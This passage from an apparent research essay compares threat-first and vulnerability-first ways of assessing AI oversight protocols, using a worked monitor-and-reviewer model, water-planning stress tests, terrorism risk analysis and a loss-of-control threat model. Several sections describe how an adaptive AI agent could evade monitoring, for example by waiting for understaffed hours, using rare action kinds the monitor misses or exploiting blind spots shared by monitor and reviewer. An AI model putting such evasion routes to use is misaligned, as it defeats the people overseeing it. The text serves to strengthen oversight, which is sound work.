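The four questions in STPA make some omissions easy to spot. If the analysts never considered a late stop order, their table has an empty cell. But if they leave a controller out of the diagram, the table shows no gap. For example, if they forget an outside contractor who maintains the alert system, nobody will ask what happens if the contractor is slow to fix a fault. Barrett and colleagues, in their study of loss of control, accept that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee to find every hazard. Analysts also cannot calculate coverage as in scenario discovery, because they have no total number of failures to divide by. Lists of defeaters have the same limitation.

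Mylius replies that it is even harder to check for gaps after an unstructured discussion. With STPA, other people can see which questions the analysts considered and can update the answers when the system changes. This is a good reason to choose a structured search over a brainstorm, but a company that does so still cannot justifiably claim to have found every hazard.

Different analysts would also draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues consider this normal for methods that rely on judgement, and argue that the written record at least lets others examine the judgements. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best available method for risks with little data and no precedent.

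A more practical objection is the effort required. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although this judgement was made with hindsight. AI may reduce the effort further, because STPA breaks the work into small, well-defined tasks. Carlucci and colleagues used one AI model to suggest loss scenarios and a separate copy to group them. They checked the scenarios themselves, but warn that the AI's suggestions may have skewed what they considered. Barrett and colleagues, in the study with the robotics company, are also concerned that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even if nobody at the company understands the system.

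The company also has to decide what to fix first, and a list of 250 loss scenarios doesn't help much until someone ranks it. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank it because, without data from inside a company, any figures would look more precise than they were. Mylius suggests concentrating on the most important loss, which is possible because STPA links each unsafe control action to the hazards and losses it could cause. But in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, seven of the eight hazards can lead to a loss of control over the company's infrastructure or code, so concentrating on that loss would remove only one hazard from the list.

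Barrett and colleagues, in their work on confidence, propose ranking defeaters by how far each would lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. A doubt that one night of drills could settle would therefore come before an equally serious and equally likely one that needs a year of records. The company could rank the causes of a late stop order in a similar way, but it would need to know how often each one occurs. Its own logs may show how often alerts wait in a queue, but for a cause that depends on an attacker, it would need the kind of estimate that goes into a threat scenario.

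## Which starting point misses fewer failures

An assessor can work carefully in either order and still miss failures. Finding out which order leads to more missed failures requires knowing every way a protocol can fail, and nobody knows that about a real protocol. An invented protocol can be simple enough for someone to list them all.

### A monitor and a reviewer

Suppose the company changes its protocol so that the monitor blocks any action it recognises as harmful, and a reviewer then reads the actions that the monitor let through. Three numbers describe how well this works:

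- *m* is the probability that the monitor catches a harmful action.
- *b* is the share of the monitor's misses that the reviewer is bound to miss too, for example because both rely on the same incomplete log.
- *r* is the share of the remaining misses that the reviewer catches.

The share of harmful actions that get past both is:

*miss rate = (1 − m) × (1 − (1 − b) × r)*

The protocol fails if the miss rate is above 5%. At present the monitor catches 92% of harmful actions, the reviewer catches half of those the monitor misses, and the company assumes that *b* is 0. The miss rate is then 0.08 × 0.5 = 4%, so the protocol passes.

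A threat-first assessor might list a software fault that lowers *m* to 0.88 and a staff shortage that lowers *r* to 0.25. Either one alone raises the miss rate to 6%, and together they raise it to 9%. The assessor therefore reports three failures and recommends a backup monitor and a reserve reviewer.

A vulnerability-first assessor starts from the 5% limit and asks how far each number would have to move, on its own, to breach it. The protocol fails if *m* drops below 0.90, *r* drops below 0.375, or *b* rises above 0.25. The threat-first assessor's report has no equivalent of the limit on *b*. If the reviewer is bound to miss just over a quarter of what the monitor misses, the protocol fails even though the monitor's performance hasn't declined and the reviewer has plenty of time.

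Several numbers can also change at once. The table gives the miss rate for 27 combinations, with failures in bold.

| Monitor (*m*) | Reviewer (*r*) | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 0.96 | 0.50 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.96 | 0.25 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.92 | 0.75 | 2.0% | 3.8% | **5.6%** |
| 0.92 | 0.50 | 4.0% | **5.2%** | **6.4%** |
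| 0.92 | 0.25 | **6.0%** | **6.6%** | **7.2%** |
| 0.88 | 0.75 | 3.0% | **5.7%** | **8.4%** |
| 0.88 | 0.50 | **6.0%** | **7.8%** | **9.6%** |
| 0.88 | 0.25 | **9.0%** | **9.9%** | **10.8%** |

Fourteen of the 27 combinations fail. A threat-first assessor who lists only threats that weaken the monitor or overload the reviewer leaves *b* at 0, and so finds only the three failures where *b* is 0, or 21% of the total. Scenario discovery could produce the box "*m* at most 0.92 and *b* at least 0.3". Of the 12 combinations in this box, 11 fail, which gives it 79% coverage and 92% density. The three failures outside the box are the ones the threat-first assessor finds, so an assessor who used both descriptions would find all 14.

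No combination fails when *m* is 0.96, because a monitor that catches at least 95% of harmful actions meets the limit without the reviewer. This may be the most useful result in the table for a safety case, because if the company could show that *m* stays above 0.95, it would not need to know *b*.

### The assumption of independence

So far the vulnerability-first assessor has had an unfair advantage, because *b* was already in the formula. Without it, the formula is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*), the usual product for two safeguards that fail independently. A vulnerability-first assessor who uses that version tests nine combinations and finds the same three failures as the threat-first assessor. The assessment would look complete, although the other 11 failures are still possible.

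A threat-first assessor can also find the other 11 if the list includes even one entry that affects both safeguards, such as a logging fault that hides some of the agent's actions from both the monitor and the reviewer. The gain in coverage comes from questioning the assumption of independence, which an assessor can do in either order. In practice, the better order is the one that makes an assessor more likely to question it.

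Threat-first assessors tend to overlook shared causes when they match each threat to one weak point, such as a fault in the monitor or a shortage of reviewers. NIST advises against relying on one-to-one pairing, partly because a single threat event can exploit several vulnerabilities. It suggests threat scenarios, meaning chains of events, and diagrams that connect each threat to all the weaknesses it could use. Here a list organised by actor has an advantage over one organised by component, because an assessor who follows one attacker from start to finish has a reason to ask whether what got past the monitor would also get past the reviewer.

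A vulnerability-first assessor has to write down how the safeguards combine before running any tests. Anyone can then challenge the decision to multiply (1 − *m*) by (1 − *r*), and adding *b* to the stress test requires only three times as many runs. Working back from the limit also helps because it leads the assessor to ask what could raise the miss rate from 4% to above 5% while both safeguards appear to be working.

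Water planners have used vulnerability-first assessment for years, but most of their assessments vary only a narrow range of conditions. *Limitations and best practice for bottom-up climate risk assessments* (Culley, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published studies and found that most vary only average annual climate and its seasonal pattern, without explicitly testing extreme rainfall or other changes. Most also don't justify this choice. Culley and colleagues think it unlikely that so many different systems are all most sensitive to averages, and warn that the resulting assessments can misrepresent the risk.

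This criticism comes from people who favour the method. At the same conference, co-author Holger Maier argued in *Shifting from modelling changes in climate to better understanding risks* (2025) that planners should begin with what makes a system fail.

Culley and colleagues recommend that planners run a sensitivity analysis before designing the stress test, to find out which changes affect the system most. In the monitor example, moving *m* or *r* alone to its worst value in the table raises the miss rate from 4% to 6%, while moving *b* alone raises it to 6.4%. A sensitivity analysis would therefore rank *b* first, provided that someone had thought to include it. Culley and colleagues also suggest comparing the stress test's results with those from climate projections. An assessor of an oversight protocol could similarly compare the stress test with a threat list, and look for any threat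 whose effects the test can't represent. NIST likewise recommends a second pass from a different starting point.

On balance, starting from vulnerabilities makes the independence assumption easier to notice. But the water studies suggest that many analysts will still vary the factors they already know how to vary, which are unlikely to include a shared blind spot.

### How neutral is a neutral search?

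An assessor who includes *b* still has to decide which values of it to try. Many water planners hope to avoid favoring particular values by using "scenario-neutral" sampling, where a scenario is one possible future. They take the widest plausible range for each factor, treat every value in that range as equally likely, and vary each factor independently. If this method were neutral, the planners' conclusions would not depend on how they sampled the futures.

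In the monitor example, the conclusion depends on the range tested. Suppose the assessor had thought a *b* above 0.2 far-fetched and tested 0, 0.1 and 0.2 instead. Only nine of the 27 combinations would then fail, and all nine have values of *m* and *r* that fail even when *b* is 0. The assessor would conclude that the shared blind spot never changes whether a combination fails, although a slightly wider range would have shown that it sometimes does.

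The result also depends on letting the factors vary independently. With *m* at 0.88 and *b* at 0.6, 7.2% of all harmful actions are invisible to both the monitor and the reviewer, but with *m* at 0.92 and *b* at 0.3, only 2.4% are. It might be more realistic to assume that this share stays the same however good the monitor is. If it is always 2.4%, *b* has to be 0.2 when *m* is 0.88, 0.3 when *m* is 0.92, and 0.6 when *m* is 0.96. A better monitor then comes with a higher *b*, because the few actions it still misses are mostly ones that the reviewer can't catch either. Only nine combinations remain, and four of them fail. The box that had 79% coverage now captures two of the four failures.

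The Colorado River provides a real case. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, studied part of the river's basin where hundreds of users hold rights to a limited supply. Under the law of prior appropriation, people with older rights receive their water first. The researchers wanted to know which changes in the river's flow would cause each user the most trouble, and they sampled possible futures in four ways:

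- a scenario-neutral sample centred on recent history
- futures based on climate projections
- futures based on reconstructions of the river's flow in the distant past
- a scenario-neutral sample wide enough to span the other three.

For each design, they used a variance-based sensitivity analysis, which divides the variation in a result among the factors that produce it. The most important factors changed with the design, as did the ranking of users by how robust their supply was. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of factors to monitor could both differ starkly. Planners use such results to decide what to measure. In the same way, a company that relied on one badly chosen sample could monitor only its reviewers' workload and overlook a growing blind spot.

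Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, found a similar effect for a reservoir system in Ethiopia. They ran the same RDM analysis with a uniform distribution, a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a version of each with a wider range. The wider ranges gave lower robustness scores, and the choice of distribution could change which vulnerabilities scenario discovery identified.

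### Scores change more than rankings

*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence that a stress test can guide decisions even when the sample affects the results this much. The study tested 4,611 plans for limiting pollution over a 100-year period in the Lake Problem, a standard invented case in which a town profits from releasing pollution into a lake but may push the lake past a tipping point.

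The team drew 18,000 futures and grouped them into 300 sets of three kinds. Some sets clustered around four very different futures, others ran in a line from the worst conditions to the best, and the rest spread evenly over the whole range. The team then scored every plan's robustness under each set, using 11 rules. One rule uses the plan's worst result, another uses its average, and a third uses the share of futures in which the plan performs acceptably.

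The scores often differed by more than 10% between types of set, but the ranking of the plans usually changed little. A planner who only wanted to pick a good plan would probably have made a similar choice with any of the sets. Most of the exceptions involved rules that measure the shape of the distribution of results, such as how lopsided it is.

How the futures were spread generally mattered more than how many each set contained (20 to 100). The scores also agreed better for the town's income, which changes smoothly with conditions, than for pollution, which can jump at the tipping point. An oversight protocol is probably more like the pollution measures, since a review queue can be under control at one workload and grow without limit at a slightly higher one.

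The stable rankings are useful for choosing between protocols, much as lower-bound estimates of risk can be enough for ranking safeguards. They are little help in a safety case because the scores themselves changed, and the company would be relying on a score if it claimed that its protocol holds in 95% of the conditions tested.

The rankings themselves also warrant caution. McPhail and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau-b, which measures how often pairs of plans keep the same order from one set of futures to another. With 4,611 plans there are more than ten million pairs, so swapping the two best plans would hardly change the statistic. McPhail and colleagues also expect their specific results to apply mainly to the lake. In an airport-planning experiment they describe, the ranking did change, with a fixed plan beating an adaptive one across a narrow range of future demand but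 losing to it across a wide range.

Rankings also changed in a flood study in northern Italy. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, compared raising the levees along the lower Po River, strengthening them and leaving them alone. Nobody knew what water level would break each of the 52 stretches of levee. The researchers first treated every level from the top of the levee to two metres below it as equally likely. They then tried 15 bell-shaped distributions, each representing a different belief about how strong the levees were.

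Five areas flooded in the simulations. In one, strengthening the levees was the best option under the uniform distribution but not under any of the 15 alternatives. In two others, the best option was either raising the levees or leaving them alone, depending on how weak people believed they were. Only the remaining two areas had the same best option under the uniform distribution and all 15 alternatives.

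### Changing the weights without new runs

Ciullo and colleagues did not have to rerun their model for each belief. They gave every existing run a weight:

*weight = probability under the new belief ÷ probability used in the original sample*

The same calculation works for the monitor and the reviewer. The table gave each of the three values of *b* a probability of one third. Suppose instead that an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that *b* is 0, a 15% chance that it is 0.3, and a 5% chance that it is 0.6, and has no view about *m* or *r*.

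| Value of *b* | Failures | Weight of each | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.80 ÷ 0.333 = 2.40 | 7.20 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.15 ÷ 0.333 = 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.05 ÷ 0.333 = 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Total | 14 | | 10.35 |

The threat-first assessor's three failures now make up 70% of the weighted total (7.20 ÷ 10.35), up from 21%, although the list and the protocol haven't changed. Any claim that one order captures a certain percentage of failures therefore depends on an assumption about how likely the conditions are, even if that assumption is unstated.

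Reweighting can't show the effect of values outside the range of the original runs, or of a factor the model left out, because there are no results for those cases to weight.

### Running several designs

Patrick Reed, who co-wrote the Colorado River study, accepts that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems. He concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that analysts should be as exploratory about their sampling designs as they are about the future. Quinn and colleagues likewise recommend working with several competing hypotheses, because nobody can tell which set of futures is most plausible. Reis and Shortridge prefer a single uniform sample with an extended range.

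These recommendations suit different purposes. An assessor looking for failures can pool the results of every design, because a failure found in one is still a failure whatever the others show. A wide range helps here, as long as someone checks that the extreme combinations could occur. An assessor estimating a percentage should report each design separately, because an average across designs would depend on how many of each kind the assessor ran. The dispute over neutral sampling therefore weakens a claim such as "the protocol holds in 95% of conditions" more than it weakens a list of the conditions in which the protocol fails.

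Running several designs doesn't help if they all leave out the same factor. Quinn and colleagues focused on water supply. In later work on the same basin, Antonia Hadjimichael and colleagues also varied users' demand for water. Reed recounts that they found neighbouring farmers with similar rights could be vulnerable to quite different pressures, and that holders of older rights were not always safer.

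In more recent work on the basin, *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems*, Hadjimichael (2026) reports that mild and severe shortages can have different main causes for the same user. The monitor example is similar. If the limit were 8% instead of 5%, only five combinations would fail, all with the weakest monitor. A company worried mainly about the worst failures would focus mostly on *m*, while one trying to stay under 5% would also have to watch *b* when the monitor is working normally.

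Hadjimichael now uses copulas, which describe mathematically how quantities vary together, instead of assuming that temperature and precipitation vary independently. An assessor could use a copula to link *m* and *b*, but would need some evidence about how they are related.

### The missing head-to-head trial

Nobody appears to have published a study, in water planning or computer security, that counts the failures each approach found in the same system. Existing comparisons describe the strengths of each approach in general terms. Fowler, McMahon and colleagues (2024), in *Climate stress testing for water systems*, consider stress tests more focused on a system's vulnerabilities than traditional methods, and potentially more open to the people affected. *The need for bottom-up assessments of climate risks and adaptation* draws on studies of three climate-sensitive systems and concludes that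 the two approaches give complementary insights into who and what is at risk. If that is right, counting the failures that only one approach found would be more informative than counting all the failures each one found.

Brown and colleagues argued that a small set of climate projections can miss serious weaknesses. Kucharski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2023) add in *Linking exploratory scenarios to process-informed insights in climate vulnerability assessments* that planners who start from vulnerabilities usually test conditions without connecting them to physical processes that could cause them.

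They solve this by varying the causes. For a dam on California's Tuolumne River, they generated weather from changes in the physical processes that drive the climate, instead of scaling rainfall up or down. The dam's performance in floods and droughts was more sensitive to these changes than to the scaling. A search that leaves out causes can therefore understate a weakness as well as include impossible conditions.

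The same could happen with an oversight protocol. Suppose a logging fault lowers *m* from 0.92 to 0.91 and raises *b* from 0 to 0.2. The change in *m* alone gives a miss rate of 4.5%, and the change in *b* alone gives 4.8%, so the protocol passes both tests. Together they give 0.09 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 5.4%, and the protocol fails. An assessor who started from the fault and traced all its effects would find this failure. An assessor who tested enough combinations of *m* and *b* would also find it, but wouldn't know that a single fault can produce it.

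A company could run the missing comparison on its own protocol. It would give two teams the same documents and the same amount of time, and ask each to work in one order. Suppose the threat-first team finds 20 failures, the vulnerability-first team finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The vulnerability-first team has then found half of the threat-first team's failures. If it also found half of all the failures there are, its 15 imply a total of:

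*20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30*

The teams have found 25 different failures between them, so about five would remain undiscovered. On this estimate, the threat-first team has found 67% of the total and the vulnerability-first team 50%. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

The estimate depends on the assumption that a failure one team misses is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. If both teams assumed that the monitor and the reviewer make independent mistakes, both would miss the failures that come from a blind spot the monitor and reviewer share, and the estimated total would be too low. The company could check for this by having a third group plant known faults in a test copy of the protocol, including some that affect two safeguards at once, and counting how many each team finds. This would still test only for the kinds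 of faults that the third group had thought of.

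## Whether an adaptive adversary undoes the comparison with climate

A list of failures gives equal weight to those an adversary could cause at will and those that would take a freak coincidence. Water planners can use climate projections to tell likely failures from unlikely ones because the climate does not respond to reservoirs. Boston would get the same rain if it doubled its storage or published a list of the droughts it could not survive.

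A capable adversary might read that list. It could wait for the night when only one reviewer is on duty, or bring about the conditions in which the monitor performs worst. If the company strengthened its night shift, the adversary could move to the new weakest point, and the old records would no longer describe its behaviour. The comparison with climate would then break down where a safety case needs it, because the claim that failure is unlikely would rest on frequencies that the adversary can change. Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, argued that an adaptable adversary turns risk management into a problem of game theory, in which each side looks for its best response to the other.

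### Probabilities that depend on what the attacker knows

The US Department of Homeland Security faced this problem after the attacks of September 2001, when it began to apply probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the family of methods that includes event trees and fault trees, to terrorism. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the practice and gave the usual formula:

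*risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences*

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Gerald Brown and Tony Cox (2011) replied that the formula can send the defences to the wrong place even if the experts who supply the probabilities are unbiased and well trained, because the experts estimate from what the defender knows, while the attacker acts on their own knowledge. In one example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

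A conventional analyst predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, because it is more likely to work, and protects heavily against it. But if the attacker can first find out whether plan B would succeed, there is a 60% chance that it would and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on plan A. Protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000.

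The better defence depends on how much the attacker can learn. The table gives the expected deaths in three cases, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

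A defender who does not know which row applies can't give a single probability for plan A. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Here that is light protection against both plans, with a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for the alternative. But if the attacker turns out to know very little, light protection results in 60,000 more deaths on average.

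They also describe the third case as having the lowest risk, because an attacker who learns that both plans would fail doesn't attack. Their own numbers don't support this. The attacker attacks less often, but the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can learn very little.

Past records can point the wrong way as well. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender knows only the bottom row of this table:

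| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for both kinds of attacker. A looks dangerous only because elite attackers have mostly used it, so the defender would naturally strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push attackers towards B, their success rate roughly doubles. A company's incident log could mislead in the same way if the most capable attempts so far happened to come by one route.

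Ezell and colleagues knew that terrorists adapt, so they proposed estimating the probability of each attack given the current defences and re-estimating it whenever the defences change. They also argued that numbers are better than the words analysts would otherwise use. In 1951, US intelligence called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The officials who had agreed on that phrase turned out to have meant odds ranging from 80–20 in favour of an attack to 80–20 against.

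Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot base an estimate on knowledge they do not have, however often they revise it. They also replied to the complaint that their examples were toys, saying that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but toy examples can't show how often the formula misleads in practice, and the formula gives the right answer in the first row of their own example. Ezell and colleagues' procedure is reasonable if the adversary learns slowly and the assessor hears about what it learns, but neither is safe to assume about a capable AI.

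Brown and Cox's remedy is closer to the vulnerability-first order than to the threat-first one. They want the government to spend less effort guessing where an attack is most likely, and more on calculating which investments would best help a system withstand or recover from many kinds of disruption. They took adaptive adversaries very seriously and concluded that ranking threats by probability was the mistake, although defenders of the threat-first order often cite such adversaries in its favour.

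### Defend, attack, defend

If nobody can say how likely each attack is, the analyst can assume that the attacker will choose the most damaging one. The Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism assessment, completed in 2006, instead used an 18-stage event tree in which experts assigned fixed probabilities to the terrorists' choices as well as to chance events. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, by Parnell, Borio and colleagues, reports that a National Research Council committee criticised the assessment for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

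Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, compared the standard method with a defender-attacker-defender model, which has three moves. The defender invests in protection. The attacker sees the investment and attacks. The defender then responds with whatever the investment has made available, such as a stock of vaccine. The analyst works backward, finding the best response to each attack, then the worst attack on each investment, and finally the investment whose worst attack does the least damage:

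*min (investment) max (attack) min (response) damage*

Parnell said that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them, according to *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, a Newswise press notice for the study. The study still used PRA to estimate attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and removed probabilities only from the attacker's choices.

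A small case shows how the three moves fit together. It comes from Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the committee's 2008 report. With a budget of 3, the defender can buy nothing, a first option that costs 2, or a second that costs 3. The damage from each attack, after the response that keeps the worst damage lowest, is as follows:

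| Investment | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First option | 9 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Second option | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The second option is best. Experts who were sure that attack 2 was coming would have bought the first option, which is cheaper and limits the damage from that attack to 5. But the attacker would have seen the purchase and switched to attack 1, which does 9 in damage.

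In this model, the defender must plan its response before knowing which attack has come, so it divides its effort between attacks 2 and 3. If the defender could tell them apart in time, the worst damage under the second option would fall from 6.5 to 6. An oversight protocol could benefit in the same way from a monitor that identifies the kind of harm under way as well as raising an alarm.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood assume that the attacker sees every investment, since a government can't hide spending on that scale from its taxpayers. An AI agent may know much less about the protocol around it. If it knows less, or if it wants something other than the greatest possible damage, the result will be no worse than the model's, as long as the agent uses one of the three attacks in the table. The analyst still has to list the attacks, and one that nobody thought of could do more damage than any of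 these three.

### Deriving the attacker's probabilities

Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, restores the probabilities but derives them from a model of the opponent's choices. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applied the method to people who attack their own organisation, criticises ordinary game theory for assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and conventional risk analysis for leaving out the adversary's strategic thinking. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2022) explains that the analyst writes down uncertain beliefs about what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and then solves the opponent's decision problem. Because the beliefs are uncertain, the solution is a probability for each action the opponent could take.

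Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, work through a decision about whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance of facing one class of terrorist and a 20% chance of facing another, about whom less is known. For each class, a computer draws one possible set of aims and beliefs, finds the choice that would serve those aims best, and repeats this 10,000 times. The first class tries to hijack a plane in 84% of the draws and the second in 39%, so the overall probability of an attempt is:

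*0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75*

On a scale from 0 to 100, the defender's expected result is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without. The 0.75 is built on guesses about terrorists' minds, but the decision does not need a figure that precise. With the same inputs, marshals are the better choice if the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. Even a defender certain of facing the second class would choose marshals.

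To predict what the terrorists will do, the defender has to consider what the terrorists expect the defender to do, which depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where they have no more information to add, use a deliberately vague distribution there, and check whether a different one would change the recommendation. The defender's own problem can also grow exponentially, according to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), and the adversary's problem, which the defender must solve as well, typically does.

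The choice of method partly determines where the assessor's ignorance enters the analysis. Merrick and Parnell (2011) observe in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* that an analyst can treat a terrorist's decision as something the defender is uncertain about or as a decision the attacker makes. An assessor of an AI system has little evidence to use in either approach. Rios and Rios Insua assume an attacker who picks whatever best serves a consistent set of aims, and nobody knows whether that describes a misaligned AI. But the assessor can try several quite different sets of aims and see whether the conclusion about the protocol changes.

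### Average-case and worst-case weights

The protocol with a monitor and a reviewer had a miss rate of 4% in normal conditions, 6% with either a software fault or a staff shortage, and 9% with both. Suppose that normal conditions hold in 90% of hours, one of the two problems occurs in 8%, and both occur in 2%. If harmful actions are equally likely in every hour, the average miss rate is:

*0.90 × 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.0426*

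The protocol passes the 0.05 threshold, but an adversary that can choose the condition raises the figure to 0.09, so the protocol fails. The monitor and the reviewer are the same in both calculations.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much control the adversary has:

| What the adversary can do | Miss rate | Against the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Neither detect nor change the conditions | 0.0426 | Passes |
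| Bring about one of the two problems | At least 0.06 | Fails |
| Recognise when both are present, and wait | 0.09 | Fails |
| Bring about both | 0.09 | Fails |

The third row is easy to overlook because an adversary that only waits does not change the recorded conditions. Both problems would still occur in 2% of hours, as the assessor predicted. Brown and Cox similarly argue that an attacker who waits for a high chance of success will succeed more often than one who does not, so the probability that an attack succeeds means little until the analyst specifies how long the attacker is prepared to wait.

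An adversary that waits for the right conditions gets fewer harmful actions through in total. Suppose it tries one harmful action an hour for 1,000 hours and nobody shuts it down. About 43 of them get through. If it acts only in the 20 hours when both problems are present, about two do. Waiting is therefore a poor strategy for an adversary that gains a little from each success and faces no penalty for being caught. It is a good strategy if a single success is enough, or if the company shuts the agent down after the first action it catches. A safety case about severe harm is mostly concerned with adversaries in these last two situations.

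The assessor may be able to settle the matter without knowing exactly how much control the adversary has. If it can choose the worst condition for a share *q* of its harmful actions, and the rest fall at random, the miss rate is:

*0.0426 + q × (0.09 − 0.0426)*

This reaches 0.05 when *q* is about 16%. Adversarial risk analysis would then only have to show whether *q* is likely to be above or below 16%, which is much easier than working out what the adversary wants. The company could also lower *q*, for example by hiding the staff rota from the agent. Secrecy has limits, because visible precautions can reveal what they protect. Rios and Rios Insua model this problem with an attacker who works out where a site is vulnerable from how the defender has protected it.

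The comparison with climate therefore holds for most of the method but not for its last step. The assessor can calculate the three miss rates without saying why a software fault or a staff shortage would occur, because the rates are the same whether the cause is bad luck or sabotage. Past frequencies are a fair guide to conditions that no adversary can cause or recognise. For the others, the assessor has to consider which ones the adversary can cause or wait for, and give the worst of those much more weight than their past frequency would justify.

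An average can be the wrong measure even without an adversary. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst, points out that expected losses are not enough for a risk-averse decision maker. Someone who would accept a steady 4% miss rate might refuse a protocol that averages 4% by doing very well on most days and disastrously on a few.

### Strategies that add a dimension to the map

Defenders of the threat-first order have a good reply to this division of labour. It treats the miss rates as facts about the protocol, in the way that a reservoir's capacity is a fact about the reservoir. But the monitor's figure of 92% is an average over the harmful actions that the company happened to test. Suppose it catches 98% of the common kinds and 50% of the rare kinds, and that the rare kinds made up an eighth of the test:

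*0.875 × 0.98 + 0.125 × 0.50 = 0.92*

If an adversary used only the rare kinds of action, the monitor would catch half of them. If a reviewer then caught half of the rest, the miss rate would be 25%, more than twice the worst figure in the table of 27 combinations. Every hour in the log might still count as normal. The missing dimension is the kind of action, which someone thinking about what an adversary would try is more likely to identify than someone thinking about queues and outages.

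A vulnerability-first assessor could have caught this case by testing a wider range. The table of combinations stopped at a monitor that catches 88%. If it had gone down to 50%, it would have shown the failure, and the assessor would then have asked what could make the monitor so poor. With a wide enough range, the table covers any new strategy that works by changing a number already in it.

Other strategies would not appear at any range of catch rates for the monitor or the reviewer, because the performance measure is wrong. The miss rate counts harmful actions, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many actions, none of which is harmful alone. Water planners can also choose the wrong measure, and many leave out extreme rainfall. They are harmed only if the weather they neglected happens to arrive, whereas an adversary may look for whatever the assessor neglected.

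Assessors can look for missing dimensions by asking people to play the adversary. The National Academies report on the bioterrorism assessment explained that a red team tries to win for the other side, which helps to show how the defenders would respond to each course of action. It also warned that such exercises can become large and complex. A red team does not have to estimate how likely its plans are. If a plan works, the assessor identifies the dimension it used, adds it to the map and runs the stress test again. The assessor thus uses the threat list to build the map rather than as an alternative to it.

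### Danger before any trigger

Taken to its limit, the vulnerability-first position leaves out the adversary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that society could enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has or could acquire enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as a catalyst sets it off. They compare this state to sitting on a powder keg. The catalyst could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", meaning a fault in a system whose aims are as intended. Their example is a rare string of characters that led early GPT models to explain the word "distribute" instead of the string itself.

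Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state because AI systems are becoming more capable while commercial and strategic pressure leads people to give them more access. Solving misalignment would not be enough in that state, since nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. Every change in a system's abilities or access also changes the risk. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless the probability of a catalyst is zero.

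The argument is useful because it lets an assessor object to a deployment without saying what the AI wants. If an agent could destroy all of a company's records and backups within a minute, the company has a problem whether the agent would do so as part of a hostile plan or because it misread an instruction.

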